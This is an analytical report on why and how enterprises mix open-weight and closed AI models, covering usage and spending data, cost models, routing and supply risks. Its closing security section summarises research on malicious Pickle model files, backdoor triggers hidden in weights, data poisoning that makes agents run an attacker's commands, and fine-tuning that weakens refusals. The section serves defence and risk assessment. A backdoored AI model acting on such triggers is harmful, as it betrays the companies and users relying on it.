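Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, has data on customers more like those of Palo Alto Networks. The Databricks AI Index draws on thousands of enterprises that use the company's Unity Gateway. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% by November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). The November share is about half the one Arora quoted. Databricks published the index on 16 November, two days before his call.

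Even 30.9% may be too high for these companies as a whole, because it covers only models that Databricks hosts itself and excludes requests that its gateway passes to outside providers. A company with its own OpenAI or Anthropic contract would probably send much of its closed-model traffic through the gateway. Databricks also earns money from hosting both kinds of model and has published a case for mixing them, so it has some interest in the trend, though less reason than a specialist host to favour one kind.

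Frontier models' share of usage among American businesses fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to data from Ramp, a spending management platform, reported by Fortune (2026). This is consistent with a move to cheaper models, but not necessarily to open-weight ones, since closed developers also sell small, cheap models. On Vercel's gateway in July, 85% of the volume that OpenAI added went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest closed model in its family.

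### Tokens and money

Tokens and spending can give very different pictures of the same market. Suppose companies send 60% of their tokens to open-weight models at $0.50 per million, and the other 40% to closed models at $5 per million. For every million tokens in total, they pay:

- Open-weight: 0.6 × $0.50 = $0.30
- Closed: 0.4 × $5.00 = $2.00

The total is $2.30, of which open-weight models take $0.30, or about 13%. In general, if t is the open-weight share of tokens and r is the price of a closed token divided by the price of an open-weight one, then:

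open-weight share of spending = t / (t + (1 − t) × r)

The prices in the example are invented, but Vercel's figures for August are close to the example. Open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of estimated spending. Vaughan-Nichols calculated from these figures that a closed-model token cost about 7.8 times as much on average. At that ratio, open-weight models would need about 89% of all tokens to account for half of the spending.

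Open-weight models' share of spending depends heavily on which models customers choose. In July 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) found that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was roughly 90% cheaper. If all the open-weight tokens in the example cost 15% less than the closed ones, open-weight models would account for 56% of spending instead of 13%. Their low share of spending on Vercel's gateway therefore reflects the popularity of very cheap models such as V4 Flash, whose average price per token there was a sixteenth of the gateway's overall average.

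Vercel calculates spending using the developer's published list price for every request, so its figures don't reflect any discounts that large customers have negotiated.

Spending is still a better guide than tokens to the work customers think is worth paying for. Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July while handling 30% of the tokens. The gap was wider in coding, the gateway's largest use, where DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens and Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. In June, Anthropic also received at least 72% of spending on back-office agents and on tools that generate apps, two uses where Vercel says mistakes are costly.

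Agents also distort the token counts. In May, according to Vercel's June index, just under a quarter of requests ended in a call to a software tool, but those requests accounted for well over half of all tokens (Vercel (2026)). When Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model built for long agent tasks, customers used about twelve times as many tokens per request with it as with the older K2.5. A company that moves one long-running agent to an open-weight model can therefore greatly increase the share of its tokens that goes to open models, even if almost all of its other work stays on the same models as before.

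### Is spending moving towards closed models?

The investor Brad Gerstner argued the opposite in July 2026, saying in an exchange with Arora that spending was shifting towards closed models. Gerstner runs Altimeter Capital, which has invested in OpenAI, so he gains if customers keep spending on closed models. Arora now has an interest too, since his company is buying one that depends on open-weight models.

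Closed models received nearly all the spending on Vercel's gateway in June, when the four largest frontier labs, all American, took 95%. Their combined share had not fallen below 93% in any earlier month Vercel had measured. But it fell to 89% in July, while the open-weight share more than doubled to 8.6%. The open-weight share then reached 14% in August.

Gerstner has a better case if he meant dollars instead of shares. Total spending on the gateway grew by 37% in July. If open-weight models had just under 4% of the June total and 8.6% of the July total, then spending on closed models grew by about 30% and accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase, even though their share fell. Gerstner may also have been thinking of direct contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Vercel's data doesn't cover.

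Ramp's figures suggest that some of those direct customers have since cut back. The top 1% of spenders, which account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, reduced their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Ara Khazarian, Ramp's chief economist, told Fortune that this was a "crack in the AI thesis" and not a sign of the bubble bursting. The drop may not last, since it covers only one month and August is a holiday month for many offices.

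The reason open-weight spending rose is more encouraging for Arora than the rise itself. More than 90% of the July increase went to Moonshot and Z.ai, mainly for two new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. Together, the two models won significant volume at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Vercel describes them as the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that had gone to closed labs. Until then, customers had mostly used open-weight models for tasks that almost any cheap model could do. Now some were paying higher prices for them, and those customers are more likely to buy post-training than ones looking for the lowest price.

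### How many companies use both?

The hybrid claim is about companies, for which there is the least evidence. Vercel reported that roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production in June. This figure defines open-weight models more broadly than the token count does, including models such as Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS regardless of who serves them.

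Using both kinds of model requires using an open-weight one, so at most one in eight of these customers used both through Vercel in June. The share across all their systems could be higher, because some may run open-weight models on their own servers or through another host. It has probably also risen since June. But open-weight models already accounted for 29% of the gateway's tokens in June, even though about seven in eight enterprise customers weren't using them there.

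Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) views the same number more positively, as part of the first strong evidence that developers' interest in open-weight models has turned into production use. That view is fair up to a point, since most of the evidence until this year was downloads and experiments, and one in eight is a substantial minority for a technology that had 11% of the gateway's tokens in April.

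Heavy users are more likely to have a mix. In May, most apps that handled more than a million requests on Vercel's gateway used 11 or more models, while most of the lowest-volume apps used just one. An app with 11 models probably uses at least one open-weight model, but Vercel doesn't report this, and a developer could reach 11 with only different versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

Databricks publishes the share of companies using two or more model providers, but even a very high share would not confirm that companies run both open and closed models. The measure treats Google's closed Gemini and open-weight Gemma as one provider, and does the same with OpenAI's GPT and GPT-OSS, so a company that uses both Gemini and Gemma counts as having only one provider. A company can also count as having two providers while using only closed models, such as Claude and GPT. The measure includes every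 provider a company has used since 20 July 2026, so if a company tried a DeepSeek model once in August and dropped it, DeepSeek would still count as one of its providers in November.

On the same call, Lee Klarich, the chief product and technology officer of Palo Alto Networks, said coding was the first use of AI to become fairly common in production, and the "vast majority" of other uses were still in experiments, pilots or development. Rauch, whose company benefits from the growth of open-weight models on its gateway, wrote in August that "enterprise adoption is still early". If most large companies have only one AI use in full production, many have not yet had to decide on a mix.

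There is little sign that companies are giving up closed models. Gillin interviewed technology executives for his article and found that enterprises were not abandoning frontier models but learning to match the model to the job. The spending figures fit this finding, since customers who move their cheap, high-volume work to DeepSeek and keep paying Anthropic for coding would produce roughly the pattern on Vercel's gateway. Separate groups of customers, some using only DeepSeek and others only Claude, could also produce that pattern.

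### How well does each version of the claim hold up?

Many companies will very likely use both open and closed models. In about four months, open-weight models grew from a small share to nearly a third of the tokens used by Databricks' customers, who can easily use closed models through the same gateway. That growth is hard to explain unless a good number of companies use both. The evidence is weaker for Riley's added condition that companies will tune the models to their own data. Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day show large demand for customised models, but not how many companies use them, and none of the gateway figures separates tuned models from unchanged ones.

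Arora's "every enterprise" is a forecast, and current adoption is far below it. In the only direct count, one in eight customers used both kinds of model, and their provider makes switching unusually easy. That share would have to rise about sevenfold to include nearly all of them. This could happen quickly if companies can choose an open-weight model from a menu in software they already have, as Databricks customers can, but that kind of adoption would not help Applied Compute much.

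The strongest version of the claim is that open-weight models will do most of the work. They already process most of the tokens on Vercel and OpenRouter, but not yet at Databricks, and in Vercel's August figures they account for far less than half of spending. Arora's 60% is therefore a reasonable description of how developers use two popular gateways, but not of what large companies do.

The open-weight share at Databricks has been rising by about six percentage points a month. At that pace, it would pass half by around March 2027, when Palo Alto Networks expects to be completing the purchase. The rise may well slow before then, since companies tend to move their easiest work first.

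## Why would a company run open-weight models alongside closed ones?

A company that already rents a good closed model needs a reason to add an open-weight one, because a second model means more testing and another supplier or server to manage. Supporters of open weights promise lower prices and more control. The labs that sell closed models reply that theirs are better and easier to use. OpenAI has also cut its prices sharply since July 2026.

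### What open weights offer

Using open-weight models can save a company a lot of money. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, compares eleven open-weight models with eight closed ones on a general index of ability. At similar scores, the cheapest open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of what a closed model cost. But closed models were cheaper at some scores, and only closed models reached the highest scores. Ornn sells data on the price of computing, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but not obviously from either kind of model being cheaper.

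How much this matters depends on a few heavy users. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the Belgian research institute imec, puts the median employee's use of AI through programming interfaces at about $140 a year, and that of the top 1% at nearly $90,000. A company with a few hundred programmers running agents all day has a strong reason to look for cheaper tokens, while one whose staff mostly ask a chatbot for help with emails does not.

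Other buyers care more about control. Falconer (2026) argues in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that companies want a say in where their data goes, how the model behaves and what happens if a supplier disappears or changes its terms. Hospitals, law firms and banks often can't send records to an outside service, but they can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Falconer works for Confluent, which sells software for moving data within companies.

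Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI laboratory Mistral, makes a more aggressive version of this argument. In a LinkedIn post reported in *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that closed providers are forcing customers to let them retain data and are gaining "immense leverage" over customers' businesses. He argued that as companies connect models to their internal records, providers learn from that data and compete with their most successful customers. Stan finds a real but limited basis for the complaint about data retention, and no evidence that providers use customers' information to choose whom to compete with. She also points out that the argument favors Mistral's own products. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models for other companies, has a similar interest in persuading customers to leave closed providers.

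Open weights also protect a company when someone else's decision makes a closed model unavailable. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became unavailable for three weeks because of US export controls. When it returned on 1 July, use on Vercel's gateway recovered almost exactly to its earlier level, but Vercel found that nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it, so many earlier users had apparently switched to something else. A company with its own copy of a model's weights would not have needed a replacement, though a contract with a second closed provider would also have helped.

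In August, DeepSeek raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, but customers can switch to other companies that host the same weights. Ornn cites counts of 18 to 22 hosts for each of several popular open-weight models on OpenRouter, with the most expensive host charging 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. Switching can make the answers worse, because some hosts store the weights at lower precision to save memory.

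### The case for a single closed provider

OpenAI argues that a company can get the variety it needs from one family of models. In an example from its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the most capable model, Sol, plans the software and resolves the hard questions, then the much cheaper Luna writes the code and runs the tests. The customer has one contract, one bill and one security review, and doesn't have to manage servers.

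This convenience seems to matter a lot. In a survey of more than 1,410 developers by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 51% of organisations that adopted open models got them into production, against 63% for closed models (Business Standard, 2026). According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of developers named infrastructure costs as a challenge, 24% named maintenance and 23% named deployment complexity. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had no reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

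In the same survey, projects supported by an established technology vendor reached production 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those built entirely in-house, a result that suits Palo Alto Networks. Some of this difference probably comes from the kind of company that hires a vendor. Still, it suggests that many buyers want support more than they want a closed model, and a vendor can sell support for open-weight models too.

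Closed providers also offer protections for customers' data. According to Mozilla, they include as standard independent security audits, terms that meet US health privacy law, and an option for the provider to keep no copy of a request. Customers can also buy some closed models through a cloud company they already use, as they can with OpenAI's models on Amazon's Bedrock service. This is enough for a company that will accept a contract as protection, but not for one whose rules forbid the data from leaving its premises.

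But a single provider may not suit every kind of work. In July, Anthropic's cheapest model on Vercel's gateway, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost just over two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while OpenAI's cheapest cost a sixth. As Vercel puts it, "Cutting costs on Anthropic means leaving Anthropic". A company that prefers Claude for difficult coding therefore has a reason to use a second supplier for simple, high-volume work, but that supplier could be OpenAI.

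### What does a token cost on a company's own server?

A company that runs its own model pays for the server whether anyone is using it or not. The cost of the computing is:

cost per million tokens = hourly server cost / (millions of tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity used)

SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* measures how fast GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, runs on an Nvidia GPU, the type of chip used for most AI models. One B200 processed 2,792 tokens a second, or about 10.05 million an hour, while keeping each user's answer flowing at a comfortable speed. At a retail rent of $2.60 an hour, a million tokens cost $0.26 at full load and $2.60 at 10% load.

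The test used requests with eight input tokens for every output token. Closed providers charge separately for input and output, so a fair comparison needs an average price weighted by the same ratio. For Luna, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, the average is (8 × $0.20 + $1.20) / 9, or $0.31 per million tokens. The last column below shows how busy the rented B200 would have to be to match each price.

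| OpenAI model | Input / output price per million | Average price at 8 to 1 | Load needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, before 30 July 2026 | $1.00 / $6.00 | $1.56 | 17% |
| Luna, from 30 July | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.31 | 83% |
| Terra, from 30 July | $2.00 / $12.00 | $3.11 | 8% |
| Sol, from 21 August | $4.00 / $20.00 | $5.78 | 4% |

Few companies keep their own chips busy enough to match Luna on price. imec cites published figures of 15% to 22% average use for servers that support a company's own developers, and says that even a well-run system rarely exceeds 25% to 35%. Programmers work about the same hours, so the company has to buy enough capacity for mid-afternoon and leave most of it idle at night. At 15% to 22% load, GLM-5 costs between $1.18 and $1.73 per million tokens. That is close to Luna's old price and roughly four to six times its new one, but still well below the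 prices of Terra and Sol.

These break-even points make the company's own server look cheaper than it is, because they leave out staff costs. Eight B200s, a common size for one server, cost about $182,000 a year to rent at that price. At 20% load, they would produce about 141 billion tokens a year at $1.29 per million. If the company also needed one engineer at $200,000 a year to look after them, the cost would rise to $2.71 per million, not far below Terra's $3.11.

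The example also ignores differences in quality, discounts for repeated text and the demands of long agent sessions. imec ran a newer model, GLM-5.2, on eight B200s for coding work and found that the server could handle only 24 sessions at once. imec concluded that a company should "probably not" buy GPUs to save money, but might have good reasons to buy them for privacy or to avoid a provider's usage limits.

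Paying a specialist host by the token avoids most of this problem, since the host can serve other customers when one is quiet. The price argument for open weights therefore applies mostly to hosted models. Customisation makes sharing harder, because a host can't use one customer's fully retrained weights to answer another's requests. Low-rank adapters help, because many customers' adapters can share one base model in memory. Customers who hire Applied Compute to train all of a model's weights will need steady traffic to keep their costs down.

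### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one at the start of December 2026. Raschka (2026) measured this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and puts their results on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

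| Model, 3 December 2026 | Type | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | Open-weight | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | Open-weight | 323 | 177 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, but that matters little to a company that could not have bought them.

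Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. It compares the gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well on cybersecurity as closed models had in the spring.

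Public tests may make the gap look smaller than it is, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. Kimi K3 solved 86.4% of imec's coding tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62.5%, but imec warns that K3 may have seen the tasks in training.

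Closed models still have a clear lead on harder coding work. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades changes to large software projects by whether the changes meet the maintainers' standards. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition reports "significant room for improvement" among open-source models, especially Western ones. Cognition trains its own bug finder from an open-weight model, as described earlier, so it has little reason to understate such models' abilities.

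User feedback may also give closed laboratories an advantage that is hard to copy. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that they could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on this feedback. Developers of open-weight models get less of it because they can't see how people use their models on other servers.

### Does the gap matter for ordinary business tasks?

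A three-month lag matters only for tasks that the closed model can do and the open-weight one can't. Both may be able to sort customer complaints or extract a delivery date from an email, in which case the company doesn't need the better model. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that companies using frontier models for everything are "chartering a jet to cross the street".

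Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the business software company DevRev, goes further. He told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models achieve almost the same accuracy on enterprise tasks, citing a benchmark that DevRev created. DevRev's own product came top when the company announced the benchmark in July, and *New Open Benchmark Creates Global Standard for Evaluating Enterprise AI* (DevRev, 2026) reports that it was 48% more accurate than Claude on identical tasks with the same underlying model. DevRev sells the software around the model, so it benefits if customers believe that the choice of model hardly matters. Pandey may still be right about simple service requests, but the benchmark is weak evidence about more demanding work.

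Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, which compares models' answers on expert professional tasks. A lead of that size means winning about 63% of direct comparisons, so K3 would produce the better answer more than a third of the time. That is good enough for a first draft that an expert will check, but perhaps not for advice that goes straight to a client.

Customisation can put an open-weight model ahead of a closed one on particular tasks. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) describes a system that adapts an open-weight model, its training data and its harness to a customer's work. On legal tasks from Harvey, Noeri's version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 40.5% at $0.92 a task, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 18.5% at $6.40. On ServiceNow's test of business operations, Noeri's version passed 50.4% at about 2 cents a task, while Opus passed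 35.8% at 39 cents.

Noeri produced these results to promote its service. It improved the harness along with the model, so Opus might have made some of the same gain in a better harness. The closed models it chose, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, were not the strongest on the market. Even so, a difference of more than twenty points at a seventh of the price is large enough that a company with a lot of similar legal work would want to try the service.

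### Routing requests among models

If models differ in price and suit different tasks, a company can save money with a router that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it well. A simple router follows rules, such as sending invoices to a small model and contracts to a large one. A more advanced router predicts which model will succeed, or tries a cheap model first and sends the task to another if the answer fails a check.

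Vercel's customers already seem to choose roughly this way, first deciding how capable a model the task needs and then comparing prices among models of that level. Vercel's earlier report, *AI Gateway production index*, found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 different models on average. In August 2026, Databricks introduced a router for coding tasks that it advertises as matching frontier quality at 30% lower cost per task. Databricks sells the router, so customers should check the saving on their own tasks.

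A wrong choice can easily cost more than the router saves. Suppose a cheap model does a task for $0.02 and succeeds 90% of the time, while a frontier model charges $0.40 and succeeds 95% of the time. Using the cheap model for 100 tasks saves $38 but causes five more failures. The saving disappears if each of those failures costs more than $7.60 to find and put right, which is about nine minutes of work for an employee who costs $50 an hour. In general, the cheap model is the better choice when:

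cost of a failure < (difference in price) / (difference in success rate)

The economics are much better when the company can check answers automatically. If it tries the cheap model first and a free, reliable check catches every failure, the frontier model only has to redo the one task in ten that the cheap model gets wrong. The average cost per task is $0.02 + 0.10 × $0.40, or $0.06. This works for code with good tests or database queries with verifiable results, but it works badly for a letter to a customer, where a confident mistake may look just like a good answer.

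Long tasks are also harder to route than short ones. Providers usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so a company that switches models halfway through a task pays full price for the new model to process the earlier text. The company also has to test each model it adds. If its traffic is modest, it may reasonably decide that two or three models are enough.

Routing doesn't require open weights. In OpenAI's example, Sol plans and Luna writes the code, and both belong to the same closed family. The popularity of routing is good evidence that companies will use several models, but it doesn't show that some of those models will be open-weight, as Arora also claims.

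### Would cheaper closed models undo the mix?

In a June 2026 post, Arora warned that high token prices would push companies towards open models. If he was right about the cause, lower prices for closed models might bring some of those companies back.

On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, three weeks after launching them. OpenAI attributes the cuts to more efficient systems, while Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. On 21 August, OpenAI also cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third, until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). DeepSeek raised its prices the same month, which narrowed the gap further.

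The open-weight share of tokens kept rising through the autumn at both Vercel and Databricks, so cheaper closed models did not stop the trend, at least in the first few months. This doesn't prove that price has little effect, because new open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 arrived at about the same time, and the share might have risen faster without OpenAI's price cuts. Some of Luna's new users also came from other closed models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), for example, moved a demonstration site to Luna from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

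Sellers of open-weight coding models may not be able to rely on low prices alone to keep customers. When Cognition plotted coding models' scores against cost in October, it singled out Opus 5.5 at the top and Luna, Haiku and Sol at the cheap end as the best value. All four are closed. A company that had adopted an open-weight coding model only because it was cheap might now have reason to switch back, which is as easy on a gateway as switching to an open model.

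If closed prices keep falling, the companies that stay with open weights will mostly be those that can't send their data outside or that have a tuned model they couldn't get elsewhere. There are probably fewer of them than buyers of cheap tokens, but they are much more like the customers Applied Compute wants. Palo Alto Networks could therefore lose a good part of the open-weight market Arora described and still have a business.

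### Who supplies the open-weight models?

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. By Mozilla's count, seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten for August were built in China. A company that wants an American model can choose Amazon Ergo, but it is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. Applied Compute's projects with Mercor used models from Z.ai, a Chinese company, so dependence on Chinese models affects the business that Palo Alto Networks is buying. Security risks, such as tampering, are a separate problem from supply.

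Size further limits which open models a company can run. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and imec could not run the model on a server with eight B200 GPUs because the weights left too little memory for the text being processed. It needed eight B300s, which have more memory, and even then K3 was about eight times slower than imec's usual Claude set-up. The smaller model that fitted on one GPU solved only about a third of the coding tasks.

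Licences for open-weight models vary too, and some restrict how the model can be used. Epoch AI marks GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted in use, but marks Google's Gemma 4 and the older Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted. The two Kimi models come from the same developer, so a company has to check the licence for each new version. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A buyer can run and alter such a model but can't fully check what it was trained on.

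Developers may also stop publishing weights. Alibaba, a leading supplier of open-weight models, offered its large Qwen3-Max model only through an API. A company that relies on free releases has no contractual right to future ones.

The Chinese government could restrict supply as well. China already has export controls on some technologies and could extend them to AI models, for example by requiring developers to get a licence before they publish weights. Officials could then delay or block new releases.

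American policy also poses some risk. Mozilla says Washington debated banning open models during the summer and decided against it.

A cut-off would hurt a company gradually, because it could keep using the weights it already had. Fable 5's customers, by contrast, lost access all at once in June. But the company's model would fall further behind with each new closed release, and it would have to retrain on an American or European base model to catch up. It could reuse its examples, tests and grader, so the cost of switching would depend largely on how good the best non-Chinese model was at the time.

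## What security risks come with running and training open-weight models?

A company that runs an open-weight model takes on security work that the developer would handle for a closed model. The company has to check the file it downloads, the weights inside the file and the data it uses for training, and then protect the tuned model in daily use.

A company first has to know which models it has. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Other models may arrive inside software a company buys. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which ran the investigation with the House's select committee on China, warns that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The two committees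 recommend an AI bill of materials, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). A software bill of materials lists a program's components and where they came from, and the AI version would do the same for models.

### Can a model file run hostile code?

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, an old format from the Python programming language, rebuilds a saved object by carrying out instructions stored in the file. An attacker can add instructions that start another program, so just loading the model could give the attacker control of a company's machine.

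The simplest defence is to accept only formats that store nothing but data, such as Safetensors and GGUF. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found Pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Engineers will therefore still encounter Pickle files, sometimes from large organisations such as NVIDIA and IBM.

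If a model comes only as a Pickle file, the company can scan it before loading it. Palo Alto Networks (2025) agreed to buy Protect AI partly for this kind of product. Scanning is difficult because harmless models use many of the same instructions as malicious ones. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, and staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them. In one study, none of the three existing scanners tested could read files packaged to exploit differences between scanners and the software that loads models. The researchers' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless ones, but they also built the test.

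A safe format protects only the loading step. The repository may also include scripts that need review, and the weights themselves may produce harmful behaviour.

### Can weights hide a trigger?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase or topic. The attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model and upload the altered copy, or plant text where a developer will collect it for training. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because the test cases don't contain the trigger and the model otherwise works normally.

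Researchers have made some progress in finding triggers. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner samples text from a suspect model, which may have memorised its poisoned examples and repeat them. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to produce fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The approach looks weaker on subtler backdoors. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers sampled 512 passages from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one passage was related to that trigger.

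Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *ToxScreen*, with mixed results. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their best method tried a list of about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often each set off the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real defender would have to guess it, which is much harder if the trigger is a phrase or a topic. Methods that searched without such a list never found the trigger.

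A trigger may also be detectable without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary cases. However, an attacker who knew the method could train a model to defeat it. Both models in the test also had fewer than 400 million weights, far fewer than the models companies use for agents.

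A model that passes a security check on arrival may still become harmful later. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself triggers the harmful behaviour, so it appears only after the company has trained the model. The company should therefore repeat its security tests after each round of training.

A company can search open weights and sometimes repair what it finds, while customers of closed models can't search the weights. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, in which researchers located internal signals tied to a trigger and suppressed the behaviour it set off by removing some of those signals.

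### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) showed that planting at least one kind of backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Researchers had assumed that attackers needed a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach each model to write gibberish after a trigger.

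A hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Writing gibberish is fairly harmless, though, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

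In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. With a trigger that could occur in ordinary work, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare trigger. Without a trigger, the model almost never issued the command, and it did as well as a clean model on ability tests.

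The poisoned text in that experiment came to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so 250 is not the number of documents needed to take over an agent. However, Hu and colleagues saw some attacks succeed when they cut the poisoned text to about 500,000 tokens, and the success rate rose with model size.

Both experiments poisoned the data that a developer collects, so the results are as relevant to closed models as to open ones. Post-training gives attackers a second opportunity, because the company supplies the training examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

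A company that retrains on corrections from users lets outsiders write part of its training data, and it can't count on clean data to dilute a bad batch. It can record where each example came from, limit how much any one source contributes and have people read a sample. If k of N examples are bad and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad example is about:

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

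Small training sets are much easier to protect than large ones. If 250 of 100,000 training examples are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If 250 of 10 million are bad, the chance is only 2.5%. People could read every one of the nearly 2,000 tasks that Applied Compute used in its second Mercor project, but they might still miss a poisoned example that looks like ordinary documentation.

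### Does fine-tuning weaken safeguards?

Developers train most models to refuse some harmful requests, and later training can weaken those refusals by accident. If every example in a company's training set shows the model doing what the user asked, nothing in the training preserves its tendency to refuse. Researchers have known about this effect since 2023. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that harmless examples weaken refusals more when the model represents them similarly to harmful ones.

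Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of responses that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. The tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o is a closed model that customers could tune through OpenAI, so using a closed provider doesn't prevent the problem.

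The damage is hard to undo completely. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data reduced a response's misalignment score from 95 to 55. The problem may be detectable from inside the model. The title of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) indicates that harmful requests can still be identified from a model's internal activity after its refusals have weakened.

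A company can include examples of good refusals in its training data, repeat its safety tests after every update and put a separate filter in front of the model. The tests cover only the requests someone thought to include, and users can sometimes get past a filter by rephrasing a request. Refusals matter more for a tuned model that talks to the public or controls software than for Cognition's bug finder, which rarely has reason to refuse anything.

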